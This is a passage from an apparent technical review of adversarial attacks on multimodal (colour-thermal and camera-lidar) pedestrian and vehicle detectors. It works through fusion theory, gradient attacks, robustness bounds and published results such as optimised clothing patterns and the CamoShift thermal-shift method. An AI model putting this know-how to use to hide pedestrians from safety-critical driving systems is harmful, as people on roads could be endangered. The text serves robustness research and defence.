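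Other designs estimate the shift and correct for it. *Weakly Aligned Cross-Modal Learning for Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2019) introduced AR-CNN, which predicts how far each candidate region is shifted between the colour and thermal images and realigns its features before fusing them. To train it, the researchers relabelled KAIST with separate boxes for each image, and they report a large gain in robustness to shifts.

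*Strip-Fusion* doesn't explicitly realign the images. It has one output branch for each modality and keeps a box only if the other branch has produced one that overlaps it enough. This removes many false alarms in misaligned scenes, though confident ones can remain. It can also discard a correct box because the matching box is missing or too far away, so the system may miss a person who registers in only one branch.

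## What the theory of fusion predicts

A second camera gives a detector more evidence about each person, but it also gives an attacker a second image to interfere with. Which effect matters more depends mainly on how the detector combines the evidence. A model small enough to work through by hand shows both effects.

### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

Let v be the evidence for a person in the visible-light image and t the evidence in the thermal image. Positive numbers favour "person", negative numbers favour "background", and zero favours neither. A simple fused detector adds them,

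z = v + t − 1

and turns the sum into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The −1 reflects the fact that most candidate boxes contain nobody. Without evidence from either camera, the confidence is 0.27. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to z = 0.41.

For a person with v = t = 2, z is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. If darkness erases the visible evidence, v drops to 0 and the confidence to 0.73, so the detector still finds the person. But if an attacker lowers v to −4, the confidence drops to 0.05, although the thermal evidence hasn't changed.

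The sum therefore protects against losing one camera's evidence, but not against strong contrary evidence. Darkness mostly removes evidence, but an optimised pattern can create contrary evidence. The attacker searches for whatever lowers the score, and the formula allows v to be negative. In this example, v only has to fall to about −0.6 to hide the person. A designer could forbid negative values of v, which would keep the confidence at 0.73 or higher whatever the attacker did to the visible image. But then a clear colour picture of a fire hydrant could no longer correct a thermal false alarm.

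A person with v = 1 and t = 3 also gets a confidence of 0.95. Erasing the visible evidence leaves 0.88, but erasing the thermal evidence leaves 0.50, which is a miss. This difference cannot be inferred from the original confidence. Detectors trained almost entirely on people with clear thermal silhouettes are likely to rely mostly on thermal evidence, as in this example, which should make them harder to fool with a printed pattern and easier to fool with insulation.

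### How far a bounded change can move the score

Suppose the visible evidence is a weighted sum of pixel values, v = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To lower v as much as possible, they darken every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then contributes a drop of ε times the size of its weight, and no other choice does better. With thermal weights u and a thermal limit of ε′, the largest possible drops in z are:

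- visible image only: ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)
- thermal image only: ε′ · (|u₁| + … + |uₘ|)
- both images: the sum of the two

A person 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall covers 4,000 pixels. If each pixel has a weight of 0.0005 or −0.0005 per brightness level, the absolute values of the weights add up to 2. Changing every pixel by two levels out of 256, each in the direction that reduces z, lowers z by 4, which takes the confidence from 0.95 to 0.27. Random changes of two levels mostly cancel out and typically move z by only about 0.06. Good performance on noisy images is therefore poor evidence that a detector can resist an attack.

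Real networks are not weighted sums of pixels, but Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derived a similar result for networks that process each modality separately and then combine the features in a linear layer. Let m be the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival. Let c be the weight that the final layer gives a modality, and τ the most that the modality's evidence can change per unit of change in its input. An attack cannot succeed if its total size, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, is below

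m / (c₁τ₁) when it alters only modality 1, or

m / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²) when it alters both.

With m = 3 and both products equal to 2, the limits are 1.5 for an attack on either modality alone and 1.06 for a joint attack. If the products are 3 for visible and 1 for thermal, the limits are 1 for visible alone, 3 for thermal alone and 0.95 for both. In this second case, altering the thermal image as well as the visible one barely lowers the limit. No change smaller than the limit can succeed, but a real attack may need a larger one. MMCert, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes as the first certified defence for multimodal models, provides similar guarantees.

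Yang and colleagues argue that over-reliance on one modality harms robustness because it increases that modality's weight c and limits what the network learns from the other modality, which keeps the lead m small. In their tests on classifying events from video and sound, attacks on the sound did more damage than attacks on the video, both with ordinary training and with three methods meant to improve robustness. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that attacks are stronger when they concentrate on the more susceptible modality.

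### Why ordinary training may not balance the cameras

Accuracy on clean data may give training no reason to prefer a balanced detector to a lopsided one. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, demonstrate this with a linear model in which the quantity to predict is

y = β₁a + β₂b + β₃s

Source 1 records a and s, and source 2 records b and s. For a pedestrian, s might be the outline of the body, which both cameras capture, while a is the colour of the clothes and b is their warmth. The fused model receives s twice, and weights it by g₁ from source 1 and g₂ from source 2. Any pair of weights with g₁ + g₂ = β₃ predicts y perfectly when both sources are clean, so balanced and unbalanced pairs perform equally well on ordinary test data.

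The usual way to make a model robust is to add noise to the whole input during training. Kim and Ghosh propose a different loss, called MaxSSN, for "maximum single source noise". It corrupts one source at a time, calculates the error in each case, and counts only the largest. If independent noise of variance 1 affects everything a source records, the expected squared error is β₁² + g₁² with noise in source 1 and β₂² + g₂² with noise in source 2. Take β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 4:

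| Training minimises | g₁ | g₂ | Error, source 1 noisy | Error, source 2 noisy | Error, both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| error with noise in both | 2 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| MaxSSN | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Ordinary robust training splits the shared weight equally between the sources, which leaves the model exposed to noise in source 2 because it already depends on that source for b. MaxSSN moves weight to source 1 and reduces the worst single-source error from 13 to 10, but the error with both sources noisy rises from 18 to 20. If source 2's own information matters even more, so that β₂² is at least β₁² + β₃², the best solution puts all the shared weight on source 1.

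If an attacker can change each recorded value by up to ε, absolute values replace the squares. As long as neither part of the shared weight is negative, changing source 1 alone can move the output by up to (1 + g₁)ε, and changing source 2 alone can move it by up to (3 + g₂)ε. Changing both can move it by up to 8ε, however the model divides the shared weight. Setting g₁ = 3 and g₂ = 1 again balances the two sources, at 4ε each.

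Kim and Ghosh conclude that when the two sources' own contributions are reasonably balanced, ordinary adversarial training against joint attacks protects equally well against single-source attacks. Their algebra supports only the weaker conclusion that this training allows the balanced solution without favouring it. The joint attack moves the output by 8ε both at the balanced solution and at g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 4, so training might just as well end at the latter, where source 2 alone can move the output by 7ε.

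### Testing the single-source loss

In a deep network, nobody knows in advance which weights handle the shared information, so Kim and Ghosh minimise their loss by training on corrupted examples. Their first algorithm, TrainSSN, alternates between clean and corrupted batches. For a corrupted batch, it makes one copy with noise in the first source and another with noise in the second, then updates the weights using the copy with the larger error. A faster version, TrainSSNAlt, skips the comparison and corrupts the sources in turn.

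They tested both on AVOD, a detector that locates cars in three dimensions from a colour camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The data came from KITTI, a driving dataset, with 3,712 frames for training and 3,769 for validation. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 191 brightness levels out of 256 for the camera. The table gives the AP for easy cars with noise in whichever source hurt the detector more:

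| How the detector joins features | Clean training | Noise in both sources | TrainSSN | TrainSSNAlt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 47.4 | 61.5 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Latent ensemble layer | 62.0 | 74.2 | 68.2 | 68.6 |
| Concatenation | 31.2 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 44.3 |

The researchers designed the latent ensemble layer, which learns what features to mix from each source. In the concatenation row, the robust methods retrained only the layers that combine features and make predictions.

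Training on single-source noise was clearly better than training on noise in both sources for the averaging detector, but worse for the other two designs on easy cars. One of those two, concatenation, is the design closest to the linear model. Averaging learned features is a different problem from dividing a known shared quantity, and the network can change its features during training. The theory therefore predicts the weakness better than it predicts which remedy will work.

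After TrainSSN, the averaging detector's AP on clean inputs was almost unchanged for easy cars, from 76.4 to 76.3, but fell from 72.7 to 67.1 for moderately difficult cars. The researchers describe its clean performance as preserved, which is true only of the first result.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, point out that these experiments used only random noise. They instead attacked camera-lidar detectors with optimised changes and found that, even without special training, the fused detectors usually resisted an attack on one sensor better than a detector using that sensor alone. However, adversarial training on one sensor often made the fused detector more vulnerable through the other. The linear model may explain this, since lowering g₁ to protect source 1 means raising g₂. Training against attacks on both sensors avoided much of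 this problem but improved robustness only slightly.

### Two detectors and a decision rule

Suppose two detectors, one for each camera, make unrelated errors. Each misses 10 per cent of people and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the places where there is nobody.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Misses if an attack defeats the visible detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may trigger a detection | 1% | 2% | 10% |
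| Both must agree | 19% | 0.01% | 100% |

If each detector independently misses 10% of people, a system that reports a person when either detector does will miss 1%. An attack on the visible-light detector leaves this system no worse at finding people than the thermal detector alone. A system that requires both detectors to agree will find 81% of people, and an attacker can hide a person from it by defeating either detector.

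The reverse is true for an attacker who wants a car to brake for a pedestrian who isn't there. This attacker has to fool only one detector under the either-or rule, but both under the agreement rule. Neither rule fully protects against both hidden and phantom pedestrians.

Independent errors are an optimistic assumption. If each detector misses a share p of people and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss the same person with probability

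p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

The counts from the 2016 KAIST experiment give a correlation of 0.43 between the colour and thermal detectors' misses, or 0.49 by day and 0.37 at night. If each detector misses 10 per cent of people, a correlation of 0.43 means the either-or rule misses 4.9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the misses were independent. The agreement rule's miss rate falls from 19 to 15 per cent, because more of the misses fall on the same people. Correlated false alarms also coincide more often. At the same correlation, the agreement rule's false-alarm rate rises from 0.01 to about 0.44 per cent.

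Training the detectors separately doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, found correlated errors between networks doing the same task even when the networks' training data, architecture and training were kept separate. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but didn't remove it. The test objects were three-dimensional handwritten digits, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about pedestrian detection.

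An attacker can also cause the two detectors' failures to coincide. If a person wears a pattern that defeats the visible detector and walks in front of a sun-heated wall where the thermal detector misses 60 per cent of people, the either-or rule misses 60 per cent rather than 10. The thermal detector has to work well in the conditions the attacker chooses, and good average performance doesn't guarantee that.

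Adding a weak detector can also do harm without an attacker. *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, an analysis of identity checks based on body measurements, considers one test that is wrong 1 per cent of the time and another that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. Over 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the weaker test makes 2,000 errors and the stronger one 200. Combined under either rule, they make 1,100. The calculation keeps each test's threshold fixed and treats both kinds of error as equally costly. A designer could instead raise the visible detector's threshold at night, so that it triggers a detection only when its confidence score is very high.

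### Combining scores with probability theory

A rule based on yes-or-no decisions throws away the difference between a score of 0.61 and one of 0.99. ProbEn, one of the late-fusion methods tested on thermally hidden people, keeps that difference. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive it from Bayes' rule. They assume that once it is known whether a box contains a person, the visible image gives no further information about the thermal one. If "person" and "background" are equally likely beforehand, which is their default, two scores s₁ and s₂ combine to

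s = s₁s₂ / (s₁s₂ + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂))

When two detectors' scores are fused, a score above 0.5 raises the other and a score below 0.5 lowers it. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.90, because two detectors that agree are stronger evidence than one. Scores of 0.9 and 0.05 become 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32.

ProbEn treats a missing box differently from a low score. It starts with the highest-scoring box, looks for boxes that overlap it with an IoU above 0.5, and combines the best one from each modality. If the other detector produced no overlapping box, the original score doesn't change, so a thermal score of 0.9 with no overlapping visible box remains 0.9. With equal priors, ProbEn adds the two detectors' log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), so a missing box counts as zero and a score of 0.05 counts as −2.9. This matches the linear example, where erasing v did less harm than making it negative.

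An attacker who lowers the visible score may thus do better by leaving a low-scoring box than by removing the box entirely. With a thermal score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.6, a visible score below about 0.14 hides the person. Detectors usually discard very low-scoring boxes before merging. If that cutoff is 0.05, the attacker has to get the visible score between 0.05 and 0.14, because below 0.05 the visible box is discarded and the thermal score of 0.9 stands unchanged. If the cutoff is above 0.14, no visible box can hide this person.

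Chen and colleagues compared ProbEn with simpler ways to merge the same two detectors. The table's last column gives log-average miss rates on KAIST, in per cent. The rate was 18.7 for the colour detector alone and 19.0 for the thermal detector alone.

| Rule for overlapping boxes | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.9 and no box | KAIST miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher score | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10.8 |
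| Average the scores | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 19.5 |
| ProbEn | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 8.6 |

Keeping the higher score resists an attack on one camera but does about two percentage points worse than ProbEn on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues consider it a fault that this method keeps the higher score even when the detectors disagree. In their example, both detectors mistake statues for pedestrians, but one of the two scores is low, so ProbEn lowers the combined score. The calculation that removes the statues can also remove a person whose clothing has fooled the visible detector.

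That mistake comes from the score given to Bayes' rule, not from the rule itself. A calibrated score of 0.05 means that one in twenty boxes with that score contains a person, but only among images like those used for calibration. If people wear a pattern designed to produce a score of 0.05, nearly all boxes with that score contain a person. Chen and colleagues adjust overconfident scores by dividing the log-odds by a constant, but this can't restore information that an attacker has falsified.

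ProbEn also counts shared evidence twice. Two identical detectors with scores of 0.8 would combine to 0.94, although the second adds no information. The researchers nevertheless reduced the KAIST miss rate to 7.7 per cent by adding a mid-fusion detector that uses both images and a better way of merging box positions. The added detector has a security drawback, because changing the visible image can now lower two of the three scores.

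Late fusion by a weighted sum of scores has much the same weakness as mid fusion. A sufficiently negative score from one network still cancels a positive score from the other. In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove a safety limit for late fusion with the same form as Yang and colleagues' limit, but the weights are those the system gives to each separate network's output.

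### What counts as a successful attack

The same altered image can hide a person from one system and make no difference to another:

| System | What hides a person | Can altering one image be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Early or mid fusion | The fused score falls below the threshold | Yes |
| Either detector may trigger, or the higher score counts | Both detectors miss the same person at the same time | Only if the other detector misses the person anyway |
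| Both detectors must agree | One detector misses the person, or their boxes don't match | Yes |
| ProbEn | The combined score falls below the threshold | Yes, if a weak box remains |

An attack's success rates against separate visible and thermal detectors do not fully determine its success rate against a system that combines them. If an object hides people from the visible detector in 90 per cent of frames and from the thermal one in 60 per cent, both detectors miss the person in 50 to 60 per cent of frames. If each rate is 40 per cent, both miss the person in 0 to 40 per cent of frames, depending on how often the attack works on both detectors in the same frame. For an attack that works on both cameras only from the front, the figure will be close to the upper end of the range. To measure success against an either-or system, which reports a person when either detector does, researchers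 have to count the frames in which both detectors miss the person.

### Assumptions that real detectors break

The linear example uses fixed weights, but many fused detectors choose their weights from the images. Suppose a detector calculates

z = 2 · (k·v + (1 − k)·t) − 1

where k is the share of weight it gives the visible image. With k = 0.5, this is the original formula. If v = −1 and t = 2, the confidence is 0.50. If the detector recognises a bright day and sets k to 0.9, it is 0.08. MBNet's lighting-based weighting works in roughly this way. Weighting that helps in ordinary daylight can therefore amplify an attack on the visible image, and only measurements on real fused detectors can establish how often that happens.

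Kim and Ghosh assume that noise in one source's copy of the shared information is unrelated to noise in the other's, as with dirt on one lens. A loose, thick coat breaks that assumption because it changes the body's outline in the visible image and how warm the same region appears in the thermal image. A detector that is robust to noise in a single source is therefore not guaranteed to withstand an object that alters both images.

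Limits on the change per pixel also describe physical attacks badly, because a patch covers only part of a person but can change that part a great deal. In the earlier example, altering 500 of the 4,000 pixels by 30 brightness levels each would lower z by 7.5, far more than altering all of them by two levels. A real network's response would level off at some point, so the exact figure means little. Joint attacks have a further problem, because a brightness level in a colour image and a degree of apparent temperature aren't comparable. The formula from Yang and colleagues adds them into one total, which doesn't show which change is easier to make in the world.

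Finally, the theory mostly treats detection as choosing a label for a known object, but a detector also has to find the object and match its boxes across the cameras. When the images are misaligned, matching can change the outcome of an attack. Under ProbEn, for example, a low-scoring visible-light box that has shifted too far no longer overlaps the thermal box, so it can't lower the thermal score and the attack fails.

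## Digital experiments on one or both image streams

Researchers can edit one camera's image in software and leave the other exactly as recorded. Physical tests rarely allow this, because an object in the scene can affect both images. Digital experiments are less realistic, however, because an attacker who sets individual pixels would have to break into the system somewhere between the camera and the detector. These experiments are therefore good evidence of how fused networks combine images, but weak evidence of what someone could do on a street.

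### One-step and iterated gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and co-authors introduced in 2014, calculates for every pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the network's error. It then moves each pixel by the full permitted amount, ε, in the direction that raises the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the image, L is the network's error, and ∇L is the gradient, the rate at which L changes with each pixel. FGSM is the best possible attack on the weighted sum of pixels in the linear example, but in a real network the gradient changes as the image changes. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the error for the first four levels and lowers it after that, FGSM with ε = 10 still brightens the pixel by ten levels, six more than is best for the attack.

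Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_next = clip(x_now + α · sign(∇L))

The clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. With α = 2, PGD would end close to the four-level peak in the example. Given enough steps, it should usually do at least as much damage as FGSM at the same ε. But five steps of one level can't move any pixel by more than five levels, however large ε is. PGD is still a standard test. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026), for example, uses three PGD-based attacks to evaluate thermal-only detectors.

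### An early visible-thermal test

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, applied both methods to MFNet, a mid-fusion visible-thermal network for driving scenes. MFNet performs semantic segmentation, so it labels every pixel as a person, a car and so on instead of drawing boxes.

The experiments used 1,569 image pairs of 480 × 640 pixels, 820 of them taken in daytime, with nine classes including background. A quarter of the pairs were used for testing. The attacks were white-box, with ε set to 10, 20 or 40 on a scale from 0 to 255.

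The researchers measured mean IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class, averaged over the classes. The table gives the percentage of the clean score that the network retained.

| Image attacked | FGSM, 10 | FGSM, 20 | FGSM, 40 | PGD, 10 | PGD, 20 | PGD, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 41.9 | 38.1 | 35.0 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 28.6 |
| Thermal | 54.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 55.2 | 40.6 | 33.2 |
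| Both | 33.7 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 35.0 | 27.6 | 27.3 |

At the smallest setting, PGD on one image reduced the network's score by almost half, even though the other image was unaltered. The drop was about the same whichever camera's image was attacked.

The real damage was probably greater than these percentages suggest, because a useless output still earns some credit. With PGD at 40 on both images, the share of correctly labelled pixels, averaged over the nine classes, was 0.111. That is one ninth, which is what a network gets if it labels the whole picture as background. Since background fills most of each picture, such an output also has a mean IoU of about 0.10, or 27 per cent of the clean score of roughly 0.38. If 27 per cent is the floor, PGD at 10 left about 35 per cent of the useful score when it altered the visible image, 38 per cent for the thermal image and 11 per cent for both. (MFNet's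 designers left the background class out of their own scores. Yu and colleagues included it.)

The iterated attack, PGD, also seems to have been run below full strength. At ε = 10, FGSM did more damage than PGD in all three rows, most clearly for the visible image, where the network retained 41.9 per cent under FGSM and 52.8 per cent under PGD. Too few or too small PGD steps would explain this, but the paper gives neither their number nor their size. A stronger attack could have pushed the PGD figures lower.

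The results include no single-modality network to support the researchers' claim that the fused network was just as vulnerable as one. They also report no control with random noise of the same size. A segmentation score can't be converted into a rate of missed pedestrians, because a network that mislabels half of a person's pixels may still have enough correct ones to place a box. The experiment does show that, for one mid-fusion network, a clean thermal image was not enough to make up for small changes to the visible one.

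Segmentation remained a common test in later work. *PAIF* (2023) and *A²RNet* (2024) both study systems that first merge the two images into one, and both try to make that step withstand attacks. *A²RNet* also covers detection.

### What counts as an equal change

The joint attack in the MFNet experiment had an advantage because ε applied to each image separately, so the attacker could change more values. A visible image of that size contains 921,600 values, three for each pixel, while a thermal image contains 307,200. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), which describes attacks on models that represent several kinds of data in a common form, suggests the smaller number of values in thermal images as one reason its attacks on them were less effective than those on colour images.

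One way to put the attacks on the same scale is to take the square root of the summed squared changes. With n pixels per image and limits of ε_v for visible and ε_t for thermal, the largest total is

√(n · (3ε_v² + ε_t²))

By this measure, a visible-only attack at 10 matches a thermal-only attack at 17.3, or a joint attack at 8.7 in each image.

The MFNet results happen to include two attacks with the same total change, a thermal-only attack at a limit of 20 and a joint attack at a limit of 10. Under FGSM, which moves nearly every value by the full limit, the thermal-only attack left 38.9 per cent of the score and the joint attack left 33.7 per cent. The joint attack also did more damage than a visible-only attack at 20, which left 38.1 per cent, even though the joint attack's total change was little more than half as large. So the larger total change in joint attacks doesn't fully explain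 why they worked better.

Labels in some parts of a picture may depend more on the visible image, and labels in other parts more on the thermal image. Suppose that, at ε = 10, half the pixels lose three units of evidence through the visible image and one through the thermal image, and these amounts are reversed for the other half. A joint attack then removes four units everywhere, while doubling the visible attack removes six units from one half and two from the other. If losing three units changes a pixel's label, the joint attack changes every label and the doubled visible attack changes half of them. This is a guess about MFNet, but it assumes only the linear account of fusion.

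Summing squares is only a convention, though, since brightness and temperature have no common unit. Even within the thermal image, a change of ten levels is 0.8 °C if the image's 255 steps span 20 °C, but 2.4 °C if they span 60 °C. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a camera and a lidar, so they limited camera changes in brightness levels and lidar changes in metres, and treated the two limits as not directly comparable. A fairer test of joint attacks would fix the total change, vary how the attacker divides it between the images, and repeat this with several definitions of the total. If a joint attack did best under all of them, the result would not depend on the choice of convention.

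### Single-sensor attacks with lidar

Researchers who combine cameras with lidar have tested the effect of attacking a single sensor more directly, and some of their results cover pedestrians. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on KITTI with three inputs: a colour image, a depth map from lidar, and another depth map from a pair of cameras. They attacked one input at a time, using ten steps of PGD and limiting the perturbation to 16 levels out of 256. The table gives the AP for pedestrians of medium difficulty.

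| Detector | No attack | Colour attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the features | 81.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Averages the three networks' outputs | 77.7 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 8.0 |
| Doesn't receive the attacked input | – | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

Detectors that never received the attacked input (bottom row) scored about 80, so the two clean inputs contained nearly all the information needed to find the pedestrians. The other detectors received the same two clean inputs and still failed because the third was corrupted. Corrupting an input lowered the score by around 70 points, compared with one or two points for leaving it out. Averaging helped only slightly with pedestrians, presumably because one sufficiently negative output can outweigh two positive ones.

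The three inputs would be less separate in the physical world, because the stereo depth map comes from camera images, so an object that alters the colour image could also alter the depth map. On a different task, recognising actions in cooking videos, Yang and colleagues also prepared attacks on single-input models and applied them to the fused network. Its accuracy at naming the verb fell from 59 per cent to between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. The attacker didn't need to know how the network fused its inputs, but the single-input models appear to have used the same feature extractors as the fused one, so the attacker still needed a large part of the network.

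These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that fusion usually helps against attacks on a single sensor. They tested their detectors on 202 frames from Waymo, another driving dataset. Without an attack, their early-fusion detector had an mAP of 0.361, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the lidar alone. When an attack covered the full camera image, early fusion held up much better than the camera-only detector. It also did better than their "late fusion" design, which is mid fusion in this report's terms because it joins features.

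The two sets of results are compatible. Wang and colleagues note that all their detectors did very badly once the changes to the full image were large enough. They limited changes to 2 levels in adversarial training, whereas the attacks in the KITTI experiment went up to 16. Fusion may well force attackers to make larger changes without stopping those who can make them. Wang and colleagues also attacked only the positions of the boxes, while the KITTI attacks targeted confidence and position together.

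*Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023) reports a less encouraging result for fusion. Patches designed for the colour image did about as much harm to a network that combined colour with depth as to one that used colour alone.

An attack on the camera alone can fool a detector that depends mainly on its second sensor. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested camera-only patches against six camera-lidar detectors, which locate objects in three dimensions and get most of their accuracy from the lidar. A patch on the target lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, although the lidar data were untouched. A patch on the background made two of the detectors miss nearby objects, including pedestrians, and lowered mAP from 0.824 to 0.353. An ordinary patch on the road did not disturb DeepInteraction, one of the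 other detectors.

An attacker may not need to alter the person, and a detector's average dependence on a sensor poorly predicts the harm that sensor can cause. The same should be true of thermal cameras, but the numbers may differ from those for lidar, because lidar measures shape and distance rather than heat.

### Joint attacks on fused pedestrian detectors

A fused pedestrian detector can cope quite well when one image is missing. *Hybrid Attention for Robust RGB-T Pedestrian Detection in Real-World Conditions* (2024) reports that its detector still beat the visible-only and thermal-only detectors in the comparison when either the visible or the thermal image was replaced with an all-black one. But designers can prepare for a black image, and it is not optimised to lower the detector's score.

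Zhu and colleagues optimised changes to both the visible-light and thermal images. Before making real clothing, they rendered simulated people from all sides, at distances of 2.5 to 20 metres, and pasted them into 500 image pairs from the FLIR-aligned dataset. Their targets included early-, mid- and late-fusion versions of ProbEn and a pair of independent YOLOv11 detectors. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

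| Simulated clothing | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, visible | YOLOv11, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Random pattern in both images | 15.6 | 12.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Optimised pattern in both images | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The optimised patterns defeated every detector, as expected when the attacker has access to each detector's internals and controls much of the person's appearance in both images. The random patterns hid almost nobody from either YOLOv11 detector, but they hid 12 to 16 per cent of people from the early- and mid-fusion detectors. Fusing the images early may create failures that would not occur with either camera alone. But YOLOv11 is a newer design than the ProbEn detectors, which could explain some or all of the difference.

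The YOLOv11 pair also resisted transferred patterns better than the fused detectors did. Patterns optimised against any one of the three fused detectors hid at most 1 per cent of people from the YOLOv11 pair. The pattern optimised against the YOLOv11 pair hid 61 per cent of people from the early-fusion detector, 86 per cent from the mid-fusion one and 38 per cent from the late-fusion one. This fits the theory that an attack has to defeat each independent detector separately but a fused detector only once.

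Independence alone did not protect a system, however. A pair of detectors of another type, Deformable DETR, missed between 49 and 92 per cent of people in patterns optimised against other systems. A single pattern optimised against all four kinds of system at once hid 76 to 99 per cent of people from four systems not used in the optimisation. The lowest figure was for AR-CNN, which realigns each region before fusing it, but the experiment does not show that the realignment made it more resistant.

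The transfer results for the independent detectors give one figure for each pair. For the YOLOv11 pair, the figure is 98.4 per cent when the pattern was optimised against that same pair. This is consistent with counting only people whom both detectors missed, since individual rates of 98.8 and 99.4 per cent allow a joint rate between 98.2 and 98.8 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues did not test the visible and thermal parts of the optimised clothing separately, or compare attacks on one and both cameras with the total change held equal. Their results therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from attacking the second camera and how much comes from the attack being stronger overall.

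### Moving the target in the thermal image

Most joint attacks change how a person or vehicle looks in the visible and thermal images but not where it appears, so a fused detector can still match the evidence from the two. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that simulated clothing, attack this matching in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*. Their method, CamoShift, makes the object's apparent position differ between the two images.

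CamoShift first optimises a patch that blends into the object's surface in the visible image. A network trained on paired colour and infrared images then predicts how the patch would look in the thermal image. Finally, the method cuts the whole object out of the thermal image, fills the hole with plausible background and pastes the object back a short distance away.

Another network chooses the direction and distance of the shift. Fused detectors work with feature maps in which each cell covers a block of the image, here 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide depending on the object's size. CamoShift may move the object by up to one and a half cells along each axis (12, 24 or 48 pixels), which is enough to put the thermal and visible evidence in different cells while the picture still looks normal. The optimisation lowers the detector's confidence at both positions and makes the visible and thermal features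 at the original position less alike.

The ordinary ASR exaggerates the effect because it counts an attack as successful even when the detector reports the object at its shifted thermal position. The researchers therefore introduced a strict ASR, which counts a success only if the detector reports nothing at either position. With a YOLOv8 detector on DroneVehicle, the ordinary ASR was 93.7 per cent and the strict ASR was 78.4 per cent, so in about one in six of the ordinary successes the detector still found the vehicle but put it in the wrong place. When a car has to brake for a pedestrian, reporting the person slightly to one side is much better than missing them.

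The main comparison is with CDUPatch, an earlier attack on both cameras that relies on the link between a patch's colours and its thermal appearance. The table shows results on COMO, a fused detector that estimates offsets between the two images, with mAP measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Strict ASR, CDUPatch | Strict ASR, CamoShift | Clean mAP | mAP, CDUPatch | mAP, CamoShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
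| LLVIP (pedestrians) | 24.3 | 57.3 | 92.8 | 82.2 | 25.6 |
| M3FD (people and vehicles) | 44.4 | 65.8 | 85.8 | 60.6 | 28.7 |
| DroneVehicle (vehicles) | 54.5 | 64.2 | 88.1 | 42.5 | 21.8 |
| VEDAI (vehicles from the air) | 49.8 | 62.5 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 33.5 |

The largest gap is on LLVIP, the only one of the four datasets that consists entirely of pedestrians. Some of CamoShift's advantage in mAP may come from the scoring. If the labels stay at the original position, a detection at the shifted position counts as both a missed object and a false alarm. On DroneVehicle, HOTCOLD, an attack originally designed for thermal cameras, had a strict ASR of 62.7 per cent against COMO, only 1.5 points below CamoShift. However, COMO's mAP was 54.0 under HOTCOLD and 21.8 under CamoShift.

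An ablation, in which the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, gives a better idea of where the effect comes from. They ran it on DroneVehicle with COMO:

| Version | Strict ASR |
|---|---|
| Basic patch | 32.3 |
| With the predicted thermal appearance | 53.1 |
| With camouflage as well | 44.2 |
| With the thermal shift as well | 60.2 |
| With a loss that balances attack strength and camouflage | 64.2 |

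The thermal-image shift added 16 points. Without it, the camouflaged patch was weaker than CDUPatch, which reached 54.5 per cent on the same data. CDUPatch was not allowed to move anything in the thermal image, so the comparison with the full attack is between a patch alone and a patch combined with image editing.

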